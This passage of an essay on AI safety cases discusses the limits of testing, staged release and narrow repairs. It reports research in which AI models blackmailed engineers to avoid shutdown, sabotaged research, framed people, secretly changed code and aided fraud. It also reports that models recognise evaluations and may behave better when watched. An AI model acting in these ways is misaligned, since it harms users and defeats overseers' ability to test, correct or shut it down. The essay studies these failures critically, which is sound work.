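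The rollback could not undo advice that people had already followed. According to the Singapore Consensus, the model had affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. How much a developer can rely on quick withdrawal depends on how much harm the model does first. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100 million conversations, on a service that handles 100 million a day, and the developer withdraws the model after five days. The failure will have happened about five times. That is a good result if the failure is a flattering answer, but a terrible one if it helps somebody start an epidemic. Field feedback only limits how often a failure repeats, so it can't justify a risk when even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

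### Does repairing a known failure prevent unknown ones?

A sycophancy test deals with one entry in the hazard log. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether such repairs also reduce $u$. In 2025, Anthropic found that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

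| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas similar to the tests, with well-behaved answers | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that more often gave ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on these tests. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model that had learned to give advice did better in the audits, although its training resembled the tests much less.

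A narrow repair can leave a model's overall rate of misbehaviour almost unchanged. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dilemma, the model misbehaves in 22% of cases of each kind, and the tests cover three. Training that lowers the rate to 1% in those three and changes nothing else lowers the overall rate only from 22% to 21.4%. It also makes the tests useless as a warning about the other 97. Kutasov and colleagues likewise call their own method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing misbehaviour in general.

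The pattern also appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

Those methods include documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through further training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the original failure probably occurred because Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act. Adding tool descriptions to the chat exercises helped, even though the model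 never needed the tools.

This is the kind of link between development steps and behaviour that an argument from rigour of process requires, but it is still loose. When Kutasov and colleagues left out one editing step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. They admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

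Broad training therefore probably reduces $u$, but nobody can say by how much, because the audits cover a finite list of situations too. Lynch and colleagues searched again in 2026, after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In simulations with models from several companies, they found four other kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling records, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. They designed the search to find failures, so their results don't show how common these are in real use. But these new kinds of failure are evidence that the list was incomplete.

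Anthropic has also used AI agents to look for training methods that correct ten known alignment failures, which could make repairs much faster. The company notes that its audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### When a model recognises the test

Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have learned about it from that training. But a model can often recognise a test that wasn't in its training data. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models distinguish transcripts of 413 tests from transcripts of 333 real uses. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. The models scored between 76% and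 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors.

These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. They don't show whether it thinks about being tested when nobody asks, or behaves differently if it does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios.

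Results from 2026 are mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. Of the episodes in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that it suspected a test, 24% were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other episodes. The two groups may differ in other ways, though, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model considered that refusing might be the right answer to a simulated evaluation, but guessed that the evaluators wanted the task done and went ahead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one group that found little effect when reasoning models say they are being tested, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37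 open models, recommends that safety claims specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

The effect on a statistical argument could be large. Let $f$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it takes a situation for real, and $a$ the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, testers will measure

$m = (1 - a)\,f$

With $a$ = 90% and $f$ = 1%, testers would see misbehaviour in 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. The stopping rule would then require ten times as many tests to support the same claim. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough. Testers can correct for this undercount only if they know $a$, and the scores from Li and colleagues are not estimates of it.

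Apollo Research faced this problem when it tested Claude 4.6. The model's output mentioned its suspicion of being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds that models distinguish internally between tests and real use, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Monitoring real conversations avoids much of the problem because they are not tests. This makes field feedback more valuable for general-purpose models, though only for failures that a developer can tolerate discovering in use.

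Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has recognised that its actions have no consequences there.

### Who should make the safety case?

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at York, proposes that the main argument should be about the whole system in which somebody uses the model. It divides the safety case into modules. One covers ethics, including privacy and fairness, and another covers the safety of the complete system, such as a car or a hospital procedure. Further modules cover AI models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models. The module on general-purpose models deals with dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

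With this division, the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe for every use. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patient records could list the ways a wrong summary might hurt a patient, and show that its staff would notice the mistake. The hospital's list would still be incomplete, but it would be far shorter than a list covering every possible use.

The approach works less well when people use a chatbot directly, because no hospital or carmaker stands between them and the developer. McDermid and colleagues would have national AI regulators oversee direct use, while existing regulators would remain responsible for areas such as shipping and medicine. National AI regulators could also look for dangers that cross industries, such as every transport booking system failing in the same way at once. This division is sensible, but the national regulator would face the same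 open-ended range of uses as the developer.

Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers adopt the name but leave out the methods those industries use, the industries' experience is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. The success of safety cases in other industries is also disputed. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. They also cite the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

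These researchers also disagree about how to challenge a safety case. McDermid and colleagues like the idea of a red team that presents regulators with an opposing "risk case". Responding to a similar proposal, Feakins and colleagues say that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases. (Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers.) The review of DeepMind's safety case supports some form of organised opposition, because people who set out to refute the argument found a counterexample in a well-known software outage.

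The Singapore Consensus supports safety cases, but it says that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and that established methods can't estimate the worst case with high confidence. It therefore gives more weight to protection outside the model. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker regardless of which model had helped or how its safeguards had failed. Containment at the level of society doesn't require a list of the ways a model can fail, though somebody still has to foresee the kind of attack.

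### Is staged release enough for now?

Someone could accept all these gaps and still argue that conservative thresholds and gradual release are enough for now. Developers would test for the few capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, stop well short of a dangerous level, and learn about everything else from use. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update comes close to this view. The company says it tests extensively before launch for the frontier risks it knows about and relies on real-world use to reveal subtler problems. The Singapore Consensus compares gradual release to clinical trials, which start small and expand, but does not claim that gradual release is enough.

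The argument has merit as long as the worst plausible failure would do limited harm. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that failures such as a tendency to blackmail did not yet pose catastrophic risks because models were not capable enough. If the same is true of unlisted failures, $u$ consists mainly of harms that people can notice and correct, and waiting for a better argument would delay useful products for little gain in safety.

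But a small first stage reveals only common problems. A stage with 10,000 users has a 63% chance of including someone affected by a failure that occurs in one user in 10,000, and a 1% chance if the failure occurs in one in a million. The developer also has to measure the right thing. GPT-4o's update went to a small group first, and those users' approval helped to hide the fault.

Conservative thresholds are also becoming harder to apply. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus reported that several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that people would misuse their models for biological weapons. It considers a major AI-enabled biological attack possible within months or years. A developer that can't show its model is below the threshold loses the part of its safety argument that covers catastrophes, and gradual release does not replace it. Developers of open-weight models can't rely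 on gradual release either, because they can't withdraw a model after the first download.
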